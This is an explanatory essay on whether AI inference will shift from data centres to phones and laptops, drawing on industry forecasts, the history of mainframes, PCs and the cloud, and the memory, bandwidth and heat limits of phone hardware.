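# Whether on-device AI will decentralise computing, and what follows for data-centre investment and AI governance

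## The claim that AI will move from data centres to personal devices

On-device AI runs on the user's own phone, tablet or laptop rather than on a server. In 2026, most AI use relies on data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. A person types a request into an app, the app sends it over the internet to a data centre, and a model there sends back a reply. Computing has shifted between shared central machines and personal ones before, and some executives, investors and academics expect AI to move from data centres to personal devices. If they are right, the companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres may be building too many. Governments would also have a problem, because some AI policy works only while models run in a small number of large, visible places.

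The best-known version of the claim comes from Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, in an interview with the YouTube host Prakhar Gupta around New Year 2026. Mukesh (2026), in *'The Biggest Threat Is...'*, described the interview as recent on 5 January, and Benzinga's *Perplexity CEO Says On-Device AI Threatens Data Centers* dated it to the week before its own story. Srinivas told Gupta that the biggest threat to a data centre is "if the intelligence can be packed ..." inside the device, because nobody would then need to send every request to one central place. He said it would then stop making sense to spend $500 billion or $5 trillion on data centres around the world. He also imagined a model that learns from the tasks its owner repeats and gradually takes them over: "That's your intelligence. You own it."

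Srinivas's claim depends on a model that runs efficiently on a local chip and does its tasks reliably, and he conceded that nobody had yet released one. He expected such models to work on MacBooks and iPads before phones. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system*, Perplexity and the chipmaker Intel presented software in June 2026 that keeps financial documents and health information on the user's computer but sends the heavy work to cloud models. Perplexity also has a financial interest in this shift because, as The Next Web pointed out, it can serve more users at lower cost if their own PCs do some of the computing.

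Investors were already worrying about this. In December 2025 the fund manager Gavin Baker predicted on a podcast that within three years a bigger phone would run a cut-down version of a leading model, free of charge. He called this "by far the most plausible and scariest bear case" for AI shares, apart from a breakdown in the scaling laws (the regularity by which larger training runs yield better models). MBI Deep Dives' *The "Edge AI" Bear Case* quoted both Baker and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to data centres. Huang nevertheless expects phones to run AI perfectly well in a few years, though he added that it might be "yesterday's AI". The article also recalled that Nilesh Jasani, an investor who took the promise of on-device AI seriously in late 2023 and early 2024, later admitted he had been wrong, because the new phones did little that was new without help from a server.

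Michael Ahn, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argues by historical analogy in *How AI’s future will echo the rise of the PC* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He compares today's AI to the mainframe, a room-sized computer that people shared through terminals, and expects personal devices to do for AI what the PC did for computing. His forecast is narrower than the comparison suggests, because companies would still produce the core models in data centres, while the device would adapt them to its owner's habits and handle everyday requests. Ahn supports this with trends (phones now carry AI chips, small models are improving) but does not say when the shift will happen or estimate how much work will move.

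### How a model runs, and why sharing makes it cheaper

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training computes these numbers and takes many powerful chips working together. Inference uses the finished model to answer a request. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but the total is large when a billion people make requests. The dispute is about inference, and nobody quoted here expects people to train large models on their phones.

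Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. To write a token, the chip has to read from memory all the parameters the model uses for that token, called the active parameters. In many recent models, these are only some of the total. The device therefore needs enough memory to hold the whole model, and enough memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second, to read the active parameters quickly. A model with 8 billion parameters, all of them active, takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits, can reduce this to 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, with some loss of accuracy. A device that reads 100 gigabytes a second can then read all the parameters 25 times a second, so it can write at most about 25 tokens a second for its one user.

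A server can read a model's parameters once and apply them to, say, 50 people's requests together, so that a single pass through memory yields 50 tokens. This technique, called batching, cuts the energy and cost of each request. A laptop, as the blogger jerryz observed in *Random Thoughts*, loads the model for one person and then sits idle for most of the day. But jerryz argues that people have bought the laptop anyway, so one more local request costs them only the electricity. That is fair for a model that fits the machine they already own, but weaker where a useful model needs more memory than they would otherwise have paid for. For businesses, Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, counted hardware, memory, energy and management among the costs that local inference moves onto the user.

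The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. The strongest models at any given time, called frontier models, are mostly closed. A local model is any model that runs on hardware the user holds, including desktop machines far more powerful than a phone. Many supposedly local products also have a cloud fallback, which sends a request to a server when the device's own model cannot handle it. The ​router decides where each request goes. According to Leodex's *Perplexity Hybrid Inference Splits AI Work Between Device and Cloud* (2026), Perplexity's system does this with a compact model on the user's machine, which identifies sensitive information and tasks that need a frontier model.

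### The case for the data centre

The consultancy Deloitte forecast the opposite of what Srinivas described. In *Why AI's next phase will likely demand more computational power, not less*, one of its predictions released on 18 November 2025, it agreed that inference was overtaking training. It put inference at a third of all AI computing in 2023 and half in 2025, and expected about two-thirds in 2026. But it expected almost all of that work to stay in large data centres or on business-owned servers that use the same chips and racks as those centres. It valued the data centres at $400 billion or more and the business servers at about $50 billion.

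Deloitte's reason was that AI companies had found new ways to use computing power. After a model's initial training, they improve it in further rounds that together take an estimated 30 times as much computation. Many models also reason at length before they answer, and this "long thinking" takes more than 100 times the computation of a simple request such as summarising an email. On this view, the AI chips in phones and PCs can handle little beyond such simple requests.

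Deloitte took both multiples from an article by Nvidia, and the two-thirds share from one by Rodrigo Liang, co-founder of the AI chip company SambaNova, so the case for more data-centre chips rests partly on figures from people who sell them. Deloitte cited no test to support its judgement of phone and PC chips. It also mentioned in passing that an AI company had just released a reasoning model that runs on PCs, but it did not know how well the model worked. The commercial interests on the other side are equally clear, since Intel would like the PC to matter again. Nvidia sells to both sides, and in August 2026 it was promoting a Perplexity agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) that runs on Nvidia's desktop AI machine.

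In *Thin Is In*, a Stratechery essay from February 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on those estimates. He thinks AI has brought back the "thin client", a device that does little more than display what a distant computer has worked out. He argues that as long as users want better answers than today's models give, the work will go wherever the best chips are. Larger models and longer tasks also need more memory than a personal device has. Hardware this expensive pays for itself only if millions of people share it and keep it busy, which is the commercial version of the batching argument. His example is OpenClaw, an agent whose software runs on the user's own machine but, for most users, still relies on models in the cloud.

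Thompson adds that memory manufacturers have shifted towards the kind of memory used in data-centre chips, so memory for phones and laptops is becoming scarcer and more expensive just as local AI needs more of it. He accepts that local inference could come back, since the user pays for the electricity and the provider pays nothing, but suspects that by then many habits and workflows will be established in the cloud.

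The two camps disagree less than the headlines suggest, because their forecasts cover different periods and could all turn out right. Deloitte was predicting only for 2026 and left room for phones and PCs to play a much bigger part "one day". Thompson's doubts concern the near term, while Baker was talking about three years ahead. A forecast for 2026 is of little use to someone financing a building meant to earn money over many years.

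### Three meanings of "centralised"

When Srinivas says of on-device AI "You own it", he conflates where the computation happens, who owns the hardware, and who controls the model, meaning who can change it, withdraw it, or decide what it will refuse to do. These often go together, as in an ordinary chatbot, but they can be separate.

| Arrangement | Where the computation runs | Who owns the hardware | Who controls the model |
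|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a website | Data centre | The provider, or a company it rents from | The provider |
| Closed model built into a phone | Phone | The user | The phone maker |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Data centre | The hosting company | The user |
| Open-weight model on a business's own servers | The business's premises | The business | The business |
| Open-weight model on a home PC | PC | The user | The user |

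A closed model on a phone runs on a chip the owner paid for, but the owner cannot inspect or retrain the model, and its maker can replace it with the next software update. A customer who runs an open-weight model on a rented remote server does not own the hardware but can alter the model and, if the host raises its prices or closes the account, take the same parameters to another host.

Hybrid systems add another kind of control, over the router that determines which requests leave the device. Mitchell, discussing Apple, argues that whoever controls the interface may also control this routing. Apple wants AI to appear in ordinary tasks while the operating system decides where the processing happens.

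Some of the benefits that people expect from on-device AI depend on who controls the models and have little to do with where they run. Ahn argues that if every investment firm relied on the same central model, one flaw in it could hit all their portfolios at once, and that a variety of personal models, which he calls algorithmic diversity, would make markets steadier. But a billion phones running the same closed model from one manufacturer would all share its flaws, just as they would if they all used one central model. Adapting each copy to its owner's data might make their errors somewhat less correlated. Firms that each choose and retrain an open-weight model would reduce the correlation a good deal more, even if they all rented space in the same data centre.

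### The argument, link by link

A Stanford team compared small local models with leading cloud models on chat and reasoning tasks. In *If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast*, the investment writer Klement (2026) argued that if the team's results hold, "we will hardly need any data centres", and the hyperscalers (the largest data-centre builders, such as Amazon and Microsoft) are wasting hundreds of billions of dollars. This moves quickly from test scores to unneeded data centres, skipping several steps. The full argument has six: local models become good enough for most of what people ask; much of the use then moves to them; demand for data centres falls short of what their builders planned for; investment falls; control over AI disperses; and policy can no longer govern it effectively.

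Controlled tests on the hardware people own can help show whether local models are good enough, as can tracking how far those models lag behind the frontier. Test scores cannot show that use will move to personal devices, because people stick with the apps they know and phone makers choose what to build in. Evidence of that move has to come from shipped products and counts of where requests are processed.

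Phones could take over most AI requests and still leave data centres with most of their inference work. MBI Deep Dives quoted figures from Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, showing that 7% of free ChatGPT users and 24% of Plus subscribers used reasoning models on a given day. Both shares had risen sharply. The article inferred that most requests are simple enough for phones to handle within a few years. Suppose that 93 of every 100 requests are simple and the other 7 each need 100 times as much computation. The simple requests then account for 93 units of work and the others for 700, so moving every simple request to phones would remove 93% of the data centres' requests but less than 12% of their inference work. They might lose a larger share of their income, because people may stop paying for a subscription once their phones answer most questions for free, which is the risk MBI Deep Dives saw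 for OpenAI. Spending and usage data are needed to establish which effect matters more for investment, whether total demand is growing fast enough to fill the capacity that phones free up, and how much planned capacity is for training, which will stay in data centres.

The last two links in the argument, about control and policy, do not really depend on the earlier ones. Open-weight models on rented servers can disperse control while data-centre investment booms, and closed models on phones can keep it concentrated while computation moves out of data centres. The evidence on who has control is in licences, update mechanisms and the terms on which manufacturers allow other companies' models onto their devices. A rule that requires a provider to watch for misuse or cut off abusers works only if the model runs on a server that someone can monitor, so it can fail for the few people who run a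 capable model at home even if everyone else stays in the cloud. Rules on training, or on the sale of large numbers of AI chips, apply before a model reaches anyone's device. Legal analysis has to establish which stage of a model's life each rule depends on.

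## What the history of computing shows about swings between central and personal machines

Ahn's comparison of today's AI to the mainframe draws on a familiar story in which computing swings from central machines to personal ones and back. People were arguing about centralisation long before the PC. Datamation (1997) recalled a July 1962 survey of 30 computing managers in Southern California, whose author already called it a major issue. Work has moved between central and personal machines several times since then, usually because one ingredient of computing (processing, storage, communication, or the labour of running the machines) had become cheap compared with the others. For AI, the important question is which of these prices is changing now.

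### Mainframes, time-sharing and Grosch's law

In the 1950s and 1960s, processing power was the scarce resource. Operators ran mainframe jobs in batches, and users waited for the printout. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, recounts that an organisation's first computer usually went to the finance and accounting department, which had payrolls and ledgers to process. Other departments had to share it at a lower priority. If they asked for their own, top managers usually refused, arguing that one big computer was cheaper than several small ones.

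The classic argument for this policy was Grosch's law, which the computer scientist Herbert Grosch put forward in a 1953 paper. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reports that he believed a machine had to be a hundred times faster to make each calculation ten times cheaper. Under this law, computing power rises with the square of cost, so a machine that costs ten times as much does a hundred times as many calculations in the same time, and each calculation costs a tenth as much.

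In Grosch's example, a multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while a big machine could do a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Each multiplication was therefore 100 times cheaper on the big machine, which by his law should have been 10,000 times as fast. That implies the desk calculator did 100 multiplications an hour, which is believable for a person pressing keys.

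Grosch's evidence for his law was thin. In a later letter, *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he recalled plotting a few "paltry points" on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950. The points included logarithm tables and punched-card machines, and he guessed some of the prices. He also conceded that the line kept fitting for decades partly because people used it to set prices.

Better data supported Grosch's rule that computing power rises with the square of cost, at least for a while. Kenneth Knight collected the speeds and rental prices of 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963, and of 63 more from 1963 to 1967. For commercial work on the earlier machines, he found that power rose with cost to the power of 2.18. The blog Shape of Code refitted his data with modern methods and got an exponent of 2.38 for the earlier machines and nearly 3 for the later ones. By then power was rising faster than the square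 of cost, which made big machines an even better bargain than Grosch's rule implied. The figures for scientific work are less reliable. Knight's exponent was 1.92 and the refitted one was 3.56, a gap so wide that the blogger suspected one of them had made a big mistake.

Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, studied firms' choices as well as machine costs. Using data on nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing, he treated the sizes firms chose as evidence of which sizes were efficient. He concluded that users behaved as if economies of scale were significant, and that the best size might be larger than any machine then in use. Yet most installed computers were small. Selwyn's explanation was that firms wanted to control their own computers, that converting programs to another system was expensive, and that sharing a machine had its own costs.

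Time-sharing was meant to overcome these barriers. A time-shared computer switches rapidly between many people at terminals, working for one while another types or thinks. Processing was still so expensive that it paid to rent a terminal and a telephone line to reach a distant machine. History of Computer Communications recounts that General Electric projected that 75% of all computers would support time-sharing by 1970, and that Business Week expected a $2.5 billion market within five years. Enthusiasts spoke of a "computer utility" that would sell computing much as power companies sell electricity. The US Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into computing and communications in 1966, and Selwyn wrote his thesis partly to establish whether computing was a natural monopoly that needed regulating like gas or electricity. Small computers became cheap before anyone had built such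 a utility on the scale its promoters imagined.

### Minicomputers, PCs and the end of the square law

The price of a basic computer fell much faster than the price of a large one. *Centralization/decentralization cycles in computing* (Peak and Azadmanesh, 1997) puts a typical mainframe at $500,000 to $2 million, while the PDP-8, one of the first commercial minicomputers, sold for about $25,000 in the mid-1960s. By 1980, according to King, a complete system with 48 kilobytes of memory, a 5-megabyte disk, a terminal and a printer cost less than $6,000. At that price, a department could buy one without asking top management. At one company that made computer printers, managers were debating whether to spend $300,000 on the data-processing centre when they discovered that other departments had spent over $1 million on small machines in the past year.

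Economists then tested Grosch's law again. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, examined the price and performance of computer systems in the 1980s and found constant returns to scale. Twice the money bought twice the power, so one large computer cost about as much as ten machines each a tenth as powerful. On hardware cost alone, a company then had no reason to centralise or decentralise. The 1989 paper *Computer hardware performance* reached the same result for mainframes and large minicomputers sold between 1981 and 1985.

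*Grosch's law re-revisited* (Ein-Dor, 1985) grouped computers by size and power, and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A buyer who had settled on a minicomputer still did well to choose a big one, but might have done better with a different kind of machine. Anderson, Grimaila and Richmond (2005) later noted that most of the support for economies of scale came from benchmarks of mathematical computation, and they used tests that imitate business transactions instead. None of these results is very secure, because the public data after Knight's are sparse and several of the later analyses had statistical problems, as Shape of Code points out. Still, by the mid-1980s buyers could not assume that the biggest machine was the best value.

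The processor was only part of the cost of a computer. Grosch had argued in his letter, written about 25 years after he formulated the law, that a small computer looks cheap only until its owner adds the disks, memory, printers and software that make it useful. King made a related point with better evidence, citing an estimate by the software engineer Barry Boehm that hardware had cost seven times as much as software in 1955, and that by 1985 software would cost nine times as much as hardware. Cheap processors had made skilled labour the scarce resource. King described a university's financial administrators who left the campus computer centre, bought a minicomputer and hired ten people to run it. Within three years they employed 40 people, had two minicomputers and were buying a third, while the computer centre had also grown.

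King thought control mattered more than cost in these disputes. Departments wanted their own machines so that nobody else could set their priorities, while top managers wanted common standards and access to information. Changing prices altered the arguments available to each side, and he expected no permanent settlement as long as prices kept changing. The same dispute could recur over AI inside companies. A department that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to wait for the IT department's approved chatbot, but it has to maintain the model itself.

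### Client-server computing and the evidence of sales

By the late 1980s many companies were connecting their PCs. In a client-server system, the PC (the client) runs the screen and some of the calculations, while a shared computer (the server) keeps the data that everyone needs. Desktop processing was now cheap, but dependable ways to connect machines from different manufacturers were scarce until standard local networks gradually supplied them. The move to client-server systems was still slow. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) attribute this to "co-invention", the work users must do to reorganise themselves around a new kind of computer. Firms with more complex or unusual applications had to do more of this work, and ready-made software did little to reduce it.

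Peak and Azadmanesh examined whether these changes formed a cycle visible in sales. They collected US sales figures for 1960 to 1996 (the 1996 figures were projections), mainly from a government survey of industry, a trade association's data book and the consultancy Gartner. They sorted the machines into mainframes, minicomputers and microcomputers, and counted PCs, workstations and word processors as microcomputers. They left out supercomputers because the data were too patchy. Figures from different agencies could differ by up to 40%, so they adjusted them to a common baseline and then converted everything to 1982 dollars.

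They counted a class of machine as dominant when its sales were growing rapidly and its market share was large. To find cycles, they fitted straight lines to sales, with a break at 1977, and examined how far each year's sales lay above or below the line. Then they added the underlying growth back in. This gave two completed cycles and the start of a third:

| Phase | Approximate years | Main reasons given |
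|---|---|---|
| Central | 1945–1978 | Economies of scale in mainframes |
| Decentralised | 1979–1984 | Cheaper and better minicomputers |
| Central | 1985–1989 | Large relational databases; poor networking standards |
| Decentralised | 1990–1997 | Desktop computers, standard networks, corporate restructuring, users' wish for autonomy |
| Hybrid central (forecast) | From 1997 | High cost of owning PCs; mainframes used as large servers; network management software |

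Peak and Azadmanesh expected a third central phase, in which mainframes would play a significant part alongside client-server technology. They based this forecast on a recent recovery in mainframe sales and on evidence that companies were putting servers in their data centres. In 1994 fewer than 1% of Gartner's large corporate clients reported servers in their data centres. A year later nearly all had some there, and by 1996 an estimated 60% had ten or more. Data centres offered better support and security, and one estimate put desktop computing at 2.8 times the cost of mainframe computing once support was included.

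They were right about the direction, and calling it a hybrid was perceptive. But their second central phase is hard to find in their own figures. Mainframe sales stopped growing in real terms around 1976 and stayed roughly flat until 1994. After the three classes reached near-equal shares in about 1984, micros kept gaining share and mainframes kept losing it, even from 1985 to 1989, when central computing supposedly dominated. Mainframe sales did rise in those years relative to a flat trend line. The first central phase was the period before smaller computers existed or sold in quantity, so the data contain only one return to the centre, a weak one lasting about five years.

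Sales are also an imperfect guide to where work happens. Peak and Azadmanesh linked the fall in mainframe sales after 1988 to a wave of outsourcing, which began when Kodak handed nearly all its data centres to IBM. They treated those years as leading up to a decentralised phase. But handing a data centre to IBM does not move work onto desktops, and if IBM can serve several customers from one machine, fewer mainframes may do more central work than before. Peak and Azadmanesh's sales data did not include computing services, so it could not show this outsourced work.

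### The web and the cloud

The central phase they had forecast did come, but with different machines. Broadband made communication cheap and fast enough for people at home to use a distant computer without noticing the distance. Some services also needed more storage and processing than any single machine could provide. A search engine, for example, has to keep an index of the web. RedMonk, a firm of technology analysts, recounts that companies such as Google found it uneconomic to keep buying bigger computers for this. They used large numbers of small ones instead. The data centres of the 2000s were therefore full of descendants of the PC, which had earlier undercut the mainframe.

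These centres had economies of scale, but different ones from those Grosch described. Shape of Code attributes them to bulk discounts and to spreading fixed costs over many systems. In Scientific American's *Looking forward*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey also pointed to more efficient buildings. Google's data centres used about 0.15 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for each kilowatt-hour of computing, much less than a typical company's own centre. He also thought that outside providers spared users the difficulty of dealing with their own IT departments. This administrative benefit was the reverse of the one departments had sought when they bought minicomputers.

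People at home had even less reason to run their own servers. A reader commenting on Freedom to Tinker (2009), a technology policy blog, wrote that fixed internet addresses and upload capacity were expensive and that internet providers often blocked or prohibited home servers. Home computers were powerful enough for much of this work, but their internet connections were inadequate and their owners generally lacked the skill to maintain them.

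### Levine's forecast

In January 2015 Peter Levine, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that work and data would move back to phones and similar devices. *Cloud-Client Computing* (Levine, 2015) observed that phones had more processing power than the large computers of earlier decades, yet mostly displayed what the cloud produced. Levine put the cost of a processor and memory in such a device at a thousandth of their cost in a server. Nobody had to pay to cool the phones either, so he called this "almost like free computing". He wrote that the next decade of computing would be about using all this power. The cloud would keep everything synchronised, and no single organisation would control the whole system.

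That decade is over, and the cloud has grown. The revenue of Amazon's cloud division rose from $7.9 billion in 2015 to $107.6 billion in 2024, according to the company's annual accounts. Levine had changed his mind about phones within two years. In December 2016 he still told a data-centre conference that cloud computing would go away "in the not-too-distant future", according to Channel Futures' *Andreessen Horowitz Partner* (2016). But in a 2017 talk, which his firm published as *The End of Cloud Computing* (2019), he called the idea that phones would replace the cloud a "cul-de-sac" and bet on cars, drones and sensors instead.

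Levine's new argument was for edge computing, which means processing data close to where it arises. He estimated that a self-driving car produced 10 gigabytes of data per mile, too much to send away, and the car could not wait for a distant computer to recognise a stop sign. Levine was right that a car needs to do this on board, but it did not follow that the cloud would decline. A car's images had never been in the cloud, so processing them on board takes no work away from existing data centres.

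Levine's 2015 forecast compared the prices of two processors. It failed because the need for shared data, constant availability and upkeep kept work in the cloud, even with cheap processors in phones. A search needs the index, a message has to be stored somewhere if the recipient's phone is off, and a shared document needs a copy that everyone can reach. Phones also have limited battery power.

Some AI requests do not face these obstacles. A phone that holds a language model can rewrite an email or summarise a document without anyone else's data, so Levine's failure is weaker evidence against Srinivas than it first appears. It is stronger evidence against on-device agents that must search the web, check live prices or work in a shared company database. Such an agent might reason on the phone, but it would still depend on servers.

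### How much of a cycle is it?

Levine justified both forecasts by describing the history of computing as alternating between central and distributed machines. James Sterbenz, a computer scientist at the University of Kansas, tried to count the alternations. Sterbenz (2017), in *To the Cloud, and Beyond!*, found a shift between local and remote computing about once a decade and predicted that "we'll dump the cloud in the 2020s" and reinvent it in the 2030s. He described his own analysis as not rigorous, and warned that the technologies overlapped and that exact dates were hard to fix. The disagreements are large:

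| Decade | Peak and Azadmanesh | Sterbenz | Levine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Central | Central, through time-sharing | Central |
| 1970s | Central until 1978 | Local, through minicomputers | Central |
| 1980s | Local until 1984, then central | Central, through shared file servers | Local |
| 1990s | Local until about 1997 | Local | Local |

The three accounts agree about the 1960s and 1990s but not about the 1970s and 1980s. Three or four swings would be too few to establish a regular period even with agreed dates, and when the dates are this flexible, one can find a cycle about to turn in almost any year. In 2003, Techdirt's *The Decentralization/Centralization Pendulum* was already describing the swings as "fad" phases, with each generation believing it had discovered something new.

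Changing costs explain the swings better. *More on smart vs. dumb, thick vs. thin* (Crawford, 2009) quotes the security consultant Hal Pomeranz, who wrote that the costs of different parts of computing rise and fall, so managers economise on one and then another. On this view, work can stay on central machines indefinitely if the price that favoured them stays low. Sterbenz's prediction for the 2020s has not come true so far, and AI has given companies a new reason to build data centres.

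When computing swings from one kind of machine to another, the kind that loses market share often keeps growing. Mainframes began losing share rapidly when minicomputers arrived in 1965, yet their real sales kept rising for about another decade, by roughly $650 million a year in 1982 dollars until 1972. Phones and the cloud grew together because each new phone sent more requests to data centres. On-device AI could similarly take a large share of requests while the number handled by data centres continues to rise.

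This is only limited reassurance for investors in data centres. Mainframe sales did not collapse when small computers spread, but after 1976 they stopped growing for nearly two decades. A manufacturer that had built factories expecting the earlier growth to continue would have had far too much capacity. A long plateau in demand could similarly hurt a data centre whose financing depends on rapid growth.

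### Good enough within the limits of the device

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues draw a different lesson from the PC. They argue that computing moved from mainframes to PCs when efficiency had improved enough for a personal machine to meet its user's needs within its power limits. The PC did not have to match the mainframe, and by analogy a small model on a laptop need not equal the best data-centre model if it can do what its owner asks.

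Their evidence is the long improvement in the energy efficiency of computing. In 2011 Koomey and three colleagues found that the number of calculations a computer could do with a given amount of electricity had doubled about every 1.6 years since the start of the computer age, a rate of about 76-fold per decade. According to AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing*, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reported in 2015 that the trend had begun to slow around 2000, and that efficiency was now doubling every 2.5 years, or about 16-fold per decade. These figures are for computers running at full output. Koomey argued in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that idle and standby modes better represent typical use, and that efficiency in those modes had recently been improving faster. That helps a phone's battery last through the day, but generating a long answer uses the phone's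 processor heavily, so the slower trend is the relevant one for on-device AI.

The argument about meeting needs is persuasive, but electricity probably did not hold back the first PCs. They plugged into the wall, and King explains departments' decisions to buy small computers in terms of purchase prices, approvals and control. Power became a tighter limit with laptops and phones, which have to run on batteries and get rid of their own heat. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' comparison is reasonable for those devices.

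Efficiency gains do not by themselves favour central or personal machines, because chips in data centres become more efficient too. Work moves to personal devices only if they improve faster than people's needs grow. An office worker's letters and budgets did not become a hundred times harder between 1980 and 1990, so the PC became able to handle them. Thompson's case for the "thin client" rests on users wanting ever better answers, which implies that AI is different. He may be right about programming and research, where a better model can take on a bigger task, but wrong about translating a menu. The PC's history suggests that tasks will move one by one, as devices become able to handle them.

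### Where AI differs from the PC

Someone with a PC in the 1980s could write and sell a program using the same kind of machine that customers would run it on. AI separates making the product from using it more sharply, because no personal device can train a leading model. In Levine's 2017 forecast, cars and sensors did most of the processing, but learning still happened in the cloud. Even if every phone could run a good model tomorrow, data centres would still have to produce the next one. The companies that could afford the training would still decide what that model was like, so phone owners would have less independence than PC owners had.

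Batching is the other big difference. Under Mendelson's constant returns, splitting work among small computers did not raise hardware costs, but moving AI requests from a shared server to separate devices loses the saving from batching. Batching and time-sharing both keep an expensive machine busy by serving many users. Time-sharing mainly filled a processor's idle time, which stopped mattering once processors were cheap enough to leave idle. Batching saves energy and money even on chips that are never idle, so cheaper chips will not remove its advantage.

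None of this overturns jerryz's point about people who already own a capable laptop. Like the departments that bought minicomputers in the 1970s, they respond to the prices they face, and a data centre can be more expensive for them even if it is cheaper for society as a whole. Whether many people are in that position depends on how useful a model can run within the memory and battery limits of an ordinary device.

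## What phone hardware can run

What a phone can run depends mostly on how much memory it has and how fast its chip can read that memory. These two figures set limits on a model's size and how fast it can generate text. The limits are simple to calculate, though real phones fall short of both.

### Memory and writing speed

The memory a model's parameters take up, in bytes, is their number multiplied by the bits stored for each, divided by eight. A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 2 GB. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 10 GB with 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so it cannot fit in a phone with 8 GB of memory. Storing the parameters at 3 bits each would reduce this to 7.5 GB, leaving half a gigabyte for the operating system, other apps and the model's own working memory.

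Most of that working memory is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token of the conversation so that the model does not have to recompute them. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each token adds about 29 KB to the cache at 16-bit precision. A conversation of 2,048 tokens needs 59 MB, but one at the model's limit of 32,768 tokens needs 940 MB, which is more than the model's parameters take up at 4 bits.

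A model's maximum writing speed is the chip's memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model's active parameters. A phone chip that reads 60 GB a second can write at most 30 tokens a second with the 4-billion-parameter model. A high-end laptop chip that reads 546 GB a second could reach about 270.

| Model | Memory for parameters | Most tokens a second at 60 GB/s | Most tokens a second at 546 GB/s |
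|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4 bits | 0.75 GB | 80 | 728 |
| 4 billion, 4 bits | 2 GB | 30 | 273 |
| 8.5 billion with 1.5 billion active, 4 bits | 4.25 GB | 80 | 728 |
| 20 billion, dense, 4 bits | 10 GB | 6, if it fitted | 55 |
| 27 billion, dense, 1 bit | 3.4 GB | 18 | 162 |

The third row is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This makes it faster but no smaller. Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* reports that the company's own LFM2.5-8B-A1B generated text 2.4 times as fast as a dense 4-billion-parameter model on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, close to the 2.7 times that the arithmetic predicts. Yet it needed 5.29 GiB of memory, because any of its 8.5 billion parameters might be required for the next token. That is more than the 4.25 GB in the table, partly because "4-bit" formats store some parameters more precisely. Apple has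 a 20-billion-parameter model of this type for its newest phones, and avoids the memory limit by keeping most of the model in flash storage.

The other way round the limit is harsher quantisation. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *PrismML fits 27B model on iPhone*, the startup PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54 GB to under 4 GB by allowing each parameter only two or three values. Performance fell by a few percentage points, mainly in recalling facts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, a page of live test results, gives scores for PrismML's models but no timings on the iPhone 17 Pro. The page omits timings when a model does not fit or takes too long.

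### Reading a long prompt

The chip's calculation speed limits how quickly a model can process the prompt before it starts to reply. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process many of them each time it reads the model's weights from memory, much as a data centre batches requests. The chip therefore spends its time on calculation, which takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token.

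*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal et al., 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on several devices. An iPhone 16 Pro read the prompt at about 600 tokens a second but wrote only 26 a second on average. If reading speed fell in proportion to model size, a 4-billion-parameter model on the same phone would need a little over a minute to read a 15,000-token report. PrismML's compression does not speed up reading much, because all 27 billion of its model's parameters still take part in the calculation. On the same assumption, that model would need about half a minute to read a 1,024-token prompt.

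In *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs*, Alvarez, Genuardi and colleagues (2025) tested how processor load grows with prompt length. They ran models on a MacBook and a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer), using only the main processor, and gave the models 19 prompts, each an extension of the last. The load rose roughly in proportion to prompt length. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells model compression, but this particular result does not favour its product.

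Writing also slows as the conversation grows, because the chip has to read the cache as well as the parameters. How much it slows depends on the model's design. Liquid AI compared two IBM models with 350 million parameters each on the Galaxy S26 Ultra. When the input grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, one kept 78% of its writing speed and the other only 34%. Both problems are worst for agents, because their prompts contain instructions, descriptions of tools and the results of earlier steps.

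### Heat and battery

A phone has no fan, so it slows its processor when it gets hot. To measure the effect, Tummalapalli and colleagues had each device write the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between essays. The iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40 tokens a second, about half the theoretical limit for a chip that reads 60 GB a second. Its speed fell to 25 within about two minutes and ended just below 24, a loss of 41%. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by about 15%, but it had started at only 12 tokens a second.

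The Samsung's smaller loss is less impressive than it looks because Tummalapalli and colleagues had turned its screen off and made it process the prompt in small pieces. They did this because the phone had overheated in earlier runs and the operating system had forced the chip down to its minimum speed. With these settings, the Samsung took 91 seconds to process a 258-token prompt, compared with half a second for the iPhone. They attribute most of that delay to the software. They tested only one phone of each kind, with one small model and one prompt, so the exact percentages may not hold for other phones.

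Even 24 tokens a second is faster than most people read, so heat hardly matters for occasional questions, but it does for models that reason at length before answering and agents that work continuously. Tummalapalli and colleagues judged both phones suitable for 5 to 10 requests an hour. Above 20 an hour, they rated the Samsung marginal and the iPhone unsuitable.

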